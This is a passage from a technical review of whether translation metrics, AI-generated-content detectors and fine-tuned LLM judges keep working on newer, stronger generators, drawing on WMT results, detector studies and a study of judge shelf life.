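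They then kept the sample size fixed by calculating the correlation over a rolling window of four or eight systems, starting with the worst and moving up one system at a time. In German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth. Replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1. Such a swing can happen by chance because four points are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. If two sets of normally distributed scores are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to give any correlation from −1 to 1. Windows of eight gave steadier results, and across all the language pairs there was no consistent trend with system quality.

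Mathur and colleagues also argued that the high correlations over all systems were partly inflated by outliers, because one or two terrible systems can produce a high correlation even when a metric cannot rank the rest. They removed systems whose human ratings were unusually far from the median. In English–German, removing 2 of 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81 and that of YiSi-2, a metric that uses the source text instead of a reference, from 0.92 to −0.01. In English–Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Some of the apparent decline among top systems therefore came from comparing them with an inflated correlation over all systems.

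None of this shows that the metrics worked well on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell. They still advised against replacing human evaluation with metrics in research, because requiring a large gain in score would reject real improvements, while accepting a small gain would let in false ones. The evidence on single sentences conflicts. The BLEURT experiment found lower agreement among good translations, but Mathur and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fomicheva and Specia that found metrics better at telling good translations apart than bad ones.

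Settling the matter required many more systems. In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) used successive versions of Google Translate. They had collected its output weekly from May 2018 to March 2024, for 1,371 sentences in 12 translation directions among English, German, Italian and Chinese. They selected versions about a month apart and removed duplicates, which left 56 to 63 versions for each direction.

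Nobody rated these translations, so Wu and colleagues assumed that newer versions were better, because companies usually test changes on people before releasing them. They measured how often each metric gave the newer of two versions the higher score, using only pairs less than a year apart. COMET-22, the 2022 version of COMET, did so for 73.9% of pairs and BLEU for 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

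Wu and colleagues then moved a window of 36 versions from the earliest to the latest. Each metric's accuracy clearly declined in at least 7 of the 12 directions and rose or stayed roughly flat in the others. In English–German, the trained metrics became more accurate over time, while the word-overlap metrics became less accurate. They read these results as support for the 2019 finding.

I would expect the same result, though, if Google Translate had simply improved more slowly in later years.

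Smaller gains between versions are harder to detect, so even an unchanged metric would become less accurate. Any update that made translations worse would also count as the metric's error. The trend is based on less data than it seems, because the first and last windows share between 9 and 16 versions. The decline in most directions is probably real, but it could be due to versions being closer in quality as easily as to mistakes being subtler.

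### Old metrics and language models in 2024

By 2024 language models had become leading translators, which tested metrics from the previous era. Freitag and colleagues collected expert ratings for three language pairs, on systems that included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their system-level measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also accounts for certainty. For each pair of systems, it computes one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores, and gives the metric 1 minus the difference between them. A metric that does not distinguish between the systems gets about 0.5.

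| Metric | Last WMT ratings used in training | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 2019 | 0.881 | 0.695 | 0.887 |
| COMET-22 | 2019 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | 2022 | 0.874 | 0.799 | 0.897 |
| GEMBA-ESA (a prompted language model) | none | 0.793 | 0.838 | 0.908 |
| BLEU | none | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |

BLEURT-20 and COMET-22 had been trained on ratings at least five years old, of systems built before language models dominated translation. They still beat BLEU in all three language pairs, and in English–German they did as well as MetricX-24, which had been trained on three more years of ratings. This is the best evidence from translation that a learned metric can stay valid on later, stronger generators.

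The prompted language model did better than all three learned metrics in the other two language pairs. Freitag and colleagues note that both pairs were new to the competition and had no ratings for fine-tuning, which may have put the learned metrics at a disadvantage. If so, the learned metrics had more trouble with unfamiliar languages than with unfamiliar translators.

However, the organisers collected human ratings only for the systems that scored best on standard automatic metrics, so the test might have excluded any good system that those metrics badly underrated.

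### The upset of 2025

The next competition produced a very different ranking. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 language pairs, using texts that a program had chosen as hard to translate. The table gives averages for the 14 pairs that had references. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracies, and the segment-level figures show how often a metric ordered two translations of the same passage as people did, counting ties. The last column excludes translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to score well on metrics.

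| Metric | System level | Segment level | System level, without possibly tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3 with a reference) | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | 0.834 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of meaning) | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF (character overlap) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | 0.769 |
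| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.749 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel-src (reads only the source text) | 0.509 | 0.193 | 0.495 |

The best metric depended on whether the task was ranking systems or ranking individual translations. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but worse than BLEU at ranking individual translations, and Claude 4 was much worse. YiSi-1 and chrF ranked individual translations best, ahead of every learned metric. At ranking systems, COMETKiwi, a top reference-free metric in 2022, barely beat Sentinel-src, a metric deliberately given no access to the translation.

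Slator, a language-industry news outlet, reported that Alon Lavie, one of the organisers, said metrics built on older training data, particularly COMET, did poorly because of biases they had absorbed. The paper confirms that COMET did poorly but does not show that the age of its data was the cause. COMET-22's training data were already old in 2024, when its system-level scores averaged 0.82 against 0.66 for BLEU. In 2025, COMET-22 scored 0.71 and BLEU scored 0.77. One more year of ageing can hardly explain the reversal, and it can't explain why BLEU's score rose.

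The evidence on whether newer training data helps is mixed. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings up to 2023, but its reference-based version scored only slightly higher than COMET-22, and it scored lower when the possibly tuned systems were excluded. Among metrics without references, MetricX-25 clearly beat COMETKiwi, 0.681 to 0.526, but it is built on a far larger language model, so the newer ratings may not explain the difference.

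Tuning explains part of COMET's poor result that year. Some developers use a metric to choose among candidate translations or to train their systems, and the metric then overrates the translations they produce. When the possibly tuned systems were excluded, COMET-22's score rose by 0.06 and matched BLEU's, which hardly changed. Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages also contributed. They reran the comparison with a simpler system-level statistic and got nearly the same scores, so the choice of statistic does not explain the result. They still call the result surprising and ask for more analysis.

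A metric that rewards similarity to a reference translation may give a system a lower score for translating better than the reference. In English–Russian, human raters placed the professional reference only 9th to 11th among 19 entries, so several systems had overtaken it. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which the reference came top with three in which it ranked low. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and similar metrics were about 0.15 lower in the second group, while the scores of several judges that used no references were higher there. The comparison is rough because the groups also differ in language, but it suggests how even an untrained metric can become outdated.

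Language models also made a kind of mistake that earlier competitions had hardly seen. Some systems translated into the wrong dialect or script, for example writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The automatic filter that selected systems for human rating missed the problem. Lavie and colleagues then tested whether each metric could identify translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86% on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and COMET-22 42%, even with the best possible cut-off for each metric. A held-out test on older translation systems could not have revealed this weakness if none of those systems made the mistake.

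WMT (2026) changed the competition again, covering 21 language pairs and adding a task of spotting passages that contain no errors. References are now edited machine translations or synthetically generated, while most earlier ones were human translations from scratch. This may favour systems that resemble the one that produced the reference, and it makes the results even harder to compare with those from 2025. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper's subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

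### One score, different levels of quality

A metric can treat systems differently without this showing in its correlations or rankings. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) tested for this in XCOMET, the best metric in the 2023 competition, using 15 Chinese–English systems. For each XCOMET score, it estimated the average human rating of translations with that score, first for all systems together and then for each system separately. If the metric treated all systems alike, the resulting curves would coincide.

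Translations with the same XCOMET score could get very different human ratings depending on which system produced them. Human ratings here are error points below zero, so higher is better. At an XCOMET score of 0.7, translations by Lan-BridgeMT, the system people rated highest, averaged −5.2, while those by NLLB-Greedy, the system they rated lowest, averaged −10.2.

To measure the effect on whole systems, von Däniken and colleagues used the shared curve to convert each system's XCOMET scores to the human scale, then subtracted the system's average human rating. The results ranged from −0.82 for Lan-BridgeMT, which XCOMET underrated, to +2.00 for NLLB-Greedy, which it overrated. That 2.82-point range is large, since the best and worst systems are only 4.47 points apart in the human ratings. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th and swapped the top two systems.

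Some of this pattern would appear even if XCOMET's errors were random and the same for every system. A middling score is more likely to be too low when it comes from a usually good system than when it comes from a poor one, so a shared curve will tend to underrate the best systems and overrate the worst. But random errors largely cancel out in an average over nearly 2,000 passages, so they are unlikely to explain why NLLB-Greedy overtook three better systems.

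As with a judge's error rates, a developer cannot know a new translator's curve until people have rated some of its output.

### Stories and summaries

There is less research on other kinds of text, but it suggests the same conclusion. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built *OpenMEVA*, a benchmark for metrics that score machine-written stories. They found that existing metrics correlated poorly with human judgements and generalised poorly, so these metrics already had little validity before story generators improved further.

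Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied metrics that check whether a summary is faithful to its source. The metrics ranked pairs of systems less accurately among the most faithful abstractive systems, which write their own sentences instead of copying them. This was probably because the metrics relied partly on word overlap with the source. Overlap helps identify weaker systems when they are the ones that depart from the source and make errors, but it is a poor guide to which of two faithful systems is better.

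## Do detectors that pass on unseen generators still work on generators released later?

Many detectors still tend to score machine-made items higher than human-made ones when the generator is new. In a 2026 study of image detectors, five detectors' average scores on the newest generators ranged from 10 points lower to 1 point higher, out of 100, than on older ones, and the detectors' ranking hardly changed. But using a detector also requires a cut-off between "human" and "machine", and a cut-off chosen on old generators can be badly wrong for a new one. In another 2026 study, the best detector caught 99.7% of machine-made paintings from familiar generators but 57% of those from a later one.

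Detectors are a useful test case because whoever builds the data set knows which items a machine made. Researchers check translation metrics, by contrast, against human ratings, which become less reliable as translations improve. Adding a new generator to a detection data set also takes little work, since nobody has to rate its output.

However, a detector judges where something came from, which may have little to do with its quality. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained detectors to spot machine-written passages in mathematical papers and had GPT-5.6 Sol check a sample of the proofs. The detectors caught most of the machine-written proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol judged correct, at rates only a few percentage points below those for proofs it judged incorrect. They flagged none of the human proofs it judged incorrect. A generator could therefore get much better at mathematics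 without becoming much harder to detect, whereas a judge of correctness would have to cope with different mistakes. Newer generators are also not always stronger. Z-Image Turbo, one of the newest in the image study, is a version built for speed.

### What AUC measures

A detector gives each item a score for how likely it is to be machine-made, and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of machine-made items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold, and so does accuracy. To measure performance independently of the threshold, researchers use AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

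AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-made one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give the human-made items higher scores.

### Leaving out one generator can give almost any answer

In *Decay-Region Group Delay as a Forensic Cue for AI-Generated Impulsive Sounds*, Chang, Sun and Lyu (2026) collected recordings of explosions and impacts, and imitations from three generators. They trained five detectors, leaving out one generator at a time, and measured the AUC on the omitted generator.

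| Detector | Stable Audio left out | ElevenLabs left out | AudioLDM2 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 | 0.918 | 0.806 | 0.457 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 0.907 | 0.820 | 0.586 |
| AST | 0.906 | 0.753 | 0.659 |
| Random forest on timing features | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| ResNet50 | 0.829 | 0.825 | 0.714 |

CNN14, a neural network for audio, reached 98.9% accuracy when its training data included all three generators. It ranked first of the five detectors when only Stable Audio was held out, but ranked last and did worse than guessing when only AudioLDM2 was held out. ResNet50 ranked last with Stable Audio held out and first with AudioLDM2 held out. Testing on a single held-out generator can therefore mislead a developer about which detector to choose and how well it will do.

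Averaging over all three generators does little to predict how a detector will do on another one, because the average rests on only three observations. CNN14's average AUC is 0.73, but its scores are so far apart that its AUC on a fourth generator could be almost anything. The hardest generator, AudioLDM2, dates from 2023 and wasn't the newest.

Text detectors show a similar spread. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 20 older language models from seven families and left out one family at a time. Their detector's accuracy ranged from 68.9% on FLAN-T5 to 97.2% on models from EleutherAI. FLAN-T5 was far from the strongest family, yet it was harder to detect than the GPT family, which included GPT-3.5 and was detected with 82.7% accuracy.

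All eight methods that Pu and colleagues compared did worst on FLAN-T5. Three of the eight rely on the statistics of an existing language model and are not trained on the other generator families, so unfamiliarity with FLAN-T5 can't be the whole reason, and some generators are harder to detect than others.

A researcher has to test the same generator twice, once with its output in the training data and once without, to separate that difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity. The 2017 test of the dialogue metric ADEM didn't make this comparison, but Huang and colleagues did. They took proofs and paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 language models write replacements, each based on the rest of the paper. Their main detector, SnapJudge, takes an image of the passage as input. They trained it on output from all 15 models, then left out four recent models one at a time. The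 table gives its detection rate on proofs, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human-written passages.

| Language model | In the training data | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.6% | 85.9% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4% | 66.8% |
| Average | 88.0% | 81.2% |

Leaving a model out of SnapJudge's training data lowered detection of that model's proofs by about 7 points on average. Detection didn't drop for GPT-5.1, perhaps because two other OpenAI models stayed in the training data, but the same was true of o4-mini, and its detection dropped 9 points. Gemini was the hardest model to detect, even when SnapJudge had trained on its proofs.

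The loss also depended on what the detector read. A version that read the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset a paper, lost 11 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that it relied on markup patterns, such as which symbols a model puts around a formula. These patterns differ between models and don't appear on the typeset page.

SnapJudge's results on held-out generators are fairly good, but they don't come from a test on later generators. When Huang and colleagues left out o4-mini, for example, the training data still included the newer GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *C-ReD* (Qing, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, also reports strong generalisation to unseen models, but one of its two held-out models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is older than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which were both in the training data.

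### Sorting generators by release date

The image study comes closer to testing detectors on later generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) built a detector called FOX, retrained four others on the same images, and tested all five on 33 generators absent from the training data. One detector, DINO-MAC, had an average AUC (multiplied by 100) of 91.5 on all 33 generators, 88.0 on the 21 released after June 2024, and 85.6 on the 14 released after December 2024. Another, SPAI, stayed at 82 to 83 across the same three groups.

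The newest 14 generators are also included in the groups of 21 and 33, which makes any fall in scores look smaller. The paper gives scores for each generator, so the 14 can be separated from the other 19. The last column of the table leaves out FLUX.2 Klein, the generator on which the detectors did worst overall.

| Detector | 19 older generators | 14 newest | 13 newest, without FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
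| FOX | 98.1 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| DINO-MAC | 95.9 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| B-Free | 93.7 | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| RINE | 87.0 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| SPAI | 81.9 | 82.5 | 84.6 |

With the groups separated, DINO-MAC falls 10.3 points instead of 5.9. The last column shows that much of the decline comes from one release, FLUX.2 Klein, on which all five detectors scored between 40 and 54, close to guessing or worse. Without it, only DINO-MAC still falls by more than two points. FLUX.2 Klein's images were still detectable, since DeFake, which was trained on other data, scored 86.5 on them.

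FLUX.2 Klein should not be dismissed as an outlier, because a developer cannot know in advance which future release will cause this kind of failure, and an average over many generators gives little indication of it.

SPAI's steady average is less reassuring than it looks. It ranged from 54 to 98 on the newest generators, and it was already as low as 49 on an older one, Recraft v2. SPAI also isn't steady by design. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the version that its developers had released, trained on different images, and its average works out at 86 on the 19 older generators and 69 on the 14 newest. Retraining therefore made SPAI slightly worse on older generators and much better on new ones. The released version of RINE dropped from 68 to 44, compared with 87.0 to 83.7 after retraining. (Some of the older generators may not have been new to the released versions.)

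The choice of training images may explain this. Gemini 2.0 Flash made 98.4% of the AI-generated ones, and ICEdit and GPT-Image-1 made the rest. These generators are fairly recent, so their images may have more in common with those of the newest 14. If so, a detector trained on them had to extrapolate less than one would expect from the release dates.

The 14 "newest" generators all came out after Chameleon, a separate set of images that Giakoumoglou and colleagues used to choose which saved version of each detector to keep. Other researchers introduced Chameleon in June 2024 and released it that December. A strict test would use only generators released after the training data was complete. But the training data includes images from GPT-Image-1, which became available only in spring 2025, so at least one of the 14, Lumina-Image 2.0, probably came out before that data was complete.

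### Do held-out scores predict later ones?

Giakoumoglou and colleagues' table allows a rough check of whether a detector's score on older held-out generators predicts its score on newer ones, though they don't calculate this themselves. The five detectors rank almost the same in both groups, with only B-Free and DINO-MAC changing places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. They also tested seven detectors as released by their developers, for which tau is 0.71, with 3 of the 21 pairs reversed. A developer who picked the best of the five on older generators would have picked FOX, which was also the best on the newest.

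The held-out scores were much less useful for predicting how far a detector would fall. DINO-MAC scored only 2 points below FOX on the older generators, but it lost 10 points on the newest ones, while FOX lost 5. It also led B-Free by 2 points on the older generators and trailed it by 3 on the newest. Five detectors, all trained on the same images, are too few for a firm conclusion, and the seven released ones differ in both design and training data. Miller and colleagues used thousands of classifiers to find their straight lines. A comparable test would need many more detectors, and it would need to sort generators by whether they came out after each detector's training data.

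Another result from the image study fits the finding by Wenzel and colleagues that success on some unfamiliar data predicts success on other unfamiliar data. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared several ways of training FOX's detector. Every version scored at least 99.4 on held-back images from the familiar generators, so those scores barely helped in choosing between them. On five unseen generators, the saved version chosen using familiar images scored 95.0, while the one chosen using Chameleon scored 99.7. This supports testing on unfamiliar generators, but the five included old ones such as BigGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the result doesn't show that such testing works for generators released later.

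### Why a fixed threshold fails

A detector can fail badly in use even when its AUC is high, because using it requires a fixed threshold and AUC doesn't depend on one. Suppose that three photographs score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20, and three images from a familiar generator score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. Three images from a new generator then score 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. Each scores higher than every photograph, so the AUC is still 1, but the detector flags only one of the three.

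*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) trained five detectors on human paintings and on images from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on further images from the same sources and kept it fixed. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later generator with a different architecture that its developer says produces better images. To keep the content similar, they had a program describe 10,000 human paintings and used the descriptions as prompts.

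| Detector | AUC, familiar generators | AUC, later generator | Detection rate, familiar generators | Detection rate, later generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.9999 | 0.966 | 99.7% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.996 | 0.926 | 97.3% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.994 | 0.878 | 96.2% | 46.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.990 | 0.880 | 94.8% | 47.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.978 | 0.796 | 92.9% | 41.9% |

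The CLIP detector's AUC fell by only 0.034, but the detector missed 43% of the new images. It still wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of the human paintings. The new images' scores had spread downwards, so many were below the threshold but still above the scores of most human paintings. On average, the five detectors caught 76% of the images in the style of Japanese woodblock prints but only 34% of those in the Realist style.

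A lower threshold would catch more of the new images but also flag more human paintings. With an AUC of 0.966, a threshold that flags 10% of human paintings must catch at least 66% of the machine-made ones, and probably catches many more. But wrongly flagging one human painting in ten would be unacceptable for most purposes. A detector with a high AUC can therefore still be unsuitable where false accusations must be rare.

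Thakur and colleagues tested only one later generator, and the results for sounds show that one generator can't settle much. But thresholds failed in the other studies too. FOX had an AUC of 90.0 on images from Adobe Firefly, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was 58.7%. When Chang and colleagues left out ElevenLabs, CNN14 had an AUC of 0.806 but an accuracy of 54.1%, on a test where guessing would get 50%. Firefly is one of the older generators in the image study, so an unfamiliar generator can cause this problem even if it isn't new. A judge that accepts every answer above a fixed score runs the same risk.

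Developers can reset a detector's threshold using only human-made material. Huang and colleagues did this for Pangram 4, a commercial text detector. Using its own labels on text extracted from the page, it caught 32.4% of the proofs written by the five leading commercial models in their study. With a new threshold, set to flag 0.1% of human-written passages from mathematical papers, it caught 65.6%. Much of that gain probably comes from adjusting to mathematics, since Pangram's developers exclude mathematical prompts from their own evaluation.

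This method would not have helped the CLIP detector. The scores of the human paintings had barely changed, so a threshold set to flag 0.2% of them would have stayed about where it was and missed the same 43%. A developer can use human-made material to estimate how many false accusations to expect, whichever generator comes next, but needs output from that generator to estimate how many machine-made items will get through.

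## Can judges trained on weaker models' answers grade stronger models' answers?

Judges trained on weaker models' answers can grade stronger models' answers, but a little less accurately. In a test on mathematics problems that ordered models by strength, these judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on stronger models' answers than on weak models' answers. Training judges on the stronger models' answers instead usually eliminated this drop. But judges with no such training showed a drop of about the same size, so the old training data probably lacked something the judges needed rather than misleading them.

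*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges by having them decide which of two answers was correct.

### How the test works

Singh and colleagues used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Both sets have answer keys, which, unlike human ratings of translations, stay reliable as the models' answers improve. Singh and colleagues had nine open-weight models answer each question 20 times and divided the models into a weak and a strong group by how often each model was right.

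| Generator | Released | Group | Correct on DeepScaleR | Correct on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | weak | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | weak | 23.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | weak | 24.3% | 40.5% |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | weak | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | strong | 41.9% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | January 2025 | strong | 42.2% | 65.0% |
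| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | strong | 48.6% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | strong | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | strong | 50.0% | 69.1% |

Each test item is a question with one right and one wrong answer, both from the same generator, so a judge can't succeed by preferring one generator's style. "Weak answers" are any answers from the weak group, right or wrong, and "strong answers" are any from the strong group. The weak and strong sets use the same questions and are the same size, with 70,000 training pairs each for DeepScaleR and 10,000 each for MMLU-Pro. Equal sizes avoid a problem with the BLEURT experiment, where the low-quality training sets were also the smallest.

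The judges are Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B (Mistral-24B below). No judge graded its own answers. One copy of each judge was trained on answers from three generators in one group, and a second copy on answers from three generators in the other.

GPT-4o wrote several explanations for each pair, each ending in a verdict, and Singh and colleagues used them to train judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate explanations that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make those explanations more likely relative to ones that reached the wrong verdict. SFT+DPO combines the two.

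A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the answer shown first would score 0%.

Let A(weak, strong) be the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers and tested on strong ones, with the training group always written first. The two main measures are

FutureProof = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)

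RefreshAdvantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong).

FutureProof is negative when a judge trained on weaker models' answers does worse at grading stronger models' answers than weaker models' answers. RefreshAdvantage measures how much training the judge on stronger models' answers improves its grading of such answers.

### Results on mathematics

The table gives accuracies on questions that were not in the training data. The differences come from the unrounded figures.

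| Judge and recipe | A(weak, weak) | A(weak, strong) | A(strong, strong) | A(strong, weak) | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.1 | −4.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 39.6 | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 42.6 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
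| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | 57.2 | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 58.8 | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 45.9 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.3 | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 68.5 | −6.2 | 5.9 |

FutureProof is negative in all nine settings and averages −3.6 points. With 2,500 test pairs in each set, chance could produce a difference of up to about 2.7 points between two accuracies, and seven of the nine falls are larger than that. The nine results aren't independent, because the settings share generators and questions.

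RefreshAdvantage is positive in all nine settings and averages 4.1 points. The largest gain is 7.6 points, for Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO, although the paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B with DPO. The paper also says that larger judges gain more from new data under DPO-based training, but the accuracies in its appendix don't support this. With DPO alone, the 8B Llama judge gains the most, at 7.0 points, compared with 4.4 for Mistral-24B and 4.3 for Ministral-8B.

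In Singh and colleagues' study, training three judges on weaker models' answers raised their accuracy on stronger models' answers by 19.3 percentage points on average, about 83% of the 23.3-point gain from training on stronger models' answers. Before any training, the judges scored 27.8%, 29.1% and 38.0% on the stronger models' answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce judges that reliably generalise to stronger models. That is fair if the standard is no loss of accuracy, but it may give the impression that training on weaker models' answers is useless.

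The choice of judge model and training method also mattered more than whether the training answers came from weaker or stronger models. Mistral-24B trained with DPO on weaker models' answers scored 65.4% when grading stronger models' answers, higher than any of the 8B judges trained on stronger models' answers.

### Harder answers or stale training data?

A fall in FutureProof could mean that strong answers are harder to judge, or that the judge's training data are out of date. Rearranging the definition of RefreshAdvantage gives

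A(weak, strong) = A(strong, strong) − RefreshAdvantage,

and substituting this into the definition of FutureProof gives

FutureProof = [A(strong, strong) − A(weak, weak)] − RefreshAdvantage.

The part in brackets compares two judges, each tested on the kind of answer it was trained on. If this gap is negative, strong answers are harder to judge even with suitable training. RefreshAdvantage measures how much of the fall would disappear with new training data.

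For Mistral-24B with DPO, the like-for-like gap is 69.7 − 68.6, which is 1.2 points when calculated from unrounded scores, and RefreshAdvantage is 4.4. FutureProof is therefore 1.2 − 4.4 = −3.2. By this calculation, stale data account for the whole fall, because the judge trained on strong answers graded them slightly better than the judge trained on weak answers graded weak ones. By contrast, the Llama judge trained with SFT has a like-for-like gap of −3.9 and a RefreshAdvantage of only 0.3, so nearly all of its fall would remain after retraining.

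Stale training data may not be the only reason judges do worse on strong answers, because the untrained judges, which had no training data from either group, also did worse on them. The averages over the nine settings, a like-for-like gap of 0.5 and a RefreshAdvantage of 4.1, seem to point to stale data alone. The next table shows each judge's accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak ones, averaged over the three training recipes for the trained judges.

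| Judge | Untrained | Trained on weak answers | Trained on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.3 | +0.4 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −3.0 | +1.8 |
| Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −3.4 | +2.6 |
| Average | −3.5 | −3.6 | +1.6 |

Before this training, the judges were less accurate on strong models' answers than on weak models' answers. Training on weak answers raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 points on strong ones, so the gain carried over almost completely and left the gap almost unchanged. Training on strong answers then made up for the gap by teaching the judges something they could not learn from weak answers.

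The difficulty of strong answers and the judge's outdated training are therefore not separate causes whose effects add up, because how hard an answer is to judge depends on what the judge has learned. The like-for-like gap also compares judges with different training data, so it will make strong answers look easier to judge if they are better training material. Averaging the last two columns of the table reduces that problem, and by that estimate strong answers are about one point harder to judge. That would attribute about a quarter of the 3.6-point fall to difficulty and the rest to the mismatch between training and test answers.

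RefreshAdvantage is probably the more useful number for a developer because it measures how much retraining would help, but computing it requires labelled answers from the new generators.

### A smaller effect on MMLU-Pro

On MMLU-Pro, Singh and colleagues trained only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

| Judge and recipe | A(weak, weak) | A(weak, strong) | A(strong, strong) | A(strong, weak) | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
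|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 33.7 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 34.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 44.5 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 44.5 | −1.0 | 2.3 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | 45.0 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 46.2 | −1.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 43.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 53.6 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 54.9 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | 53.9 | 52.9 | 57.3 | 55.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 |

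FutureProof is again negative in all six settings, but it averages only −0.9, and any one of the drops could be due to chance. The untrained judges' gaps were −1.3 and −1.4, so training on weaker models' answers again did not widen the gap. RefreshAdvantage averages 2.7, so retraining helped even though the old judges had lost little accuracy.

Singh and colleagues suggest that judges lose less on questions about knowledge than on questions that need long reasoning. That may be right, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The MMLU-Pro judges were trained on a seventh as much data, and the gap in strength between the two groups of generators was somewhat smaller (about 20 points on average for these judges, versus 25 on DeepScaleR).

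### Can a retrained judge still grade older models?

A developer who replaces an old judge may still want to grade older models, for example to keep a leaderboard consistent. Singh and colleagues measure the cost of replacing it as

BackCompatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak).

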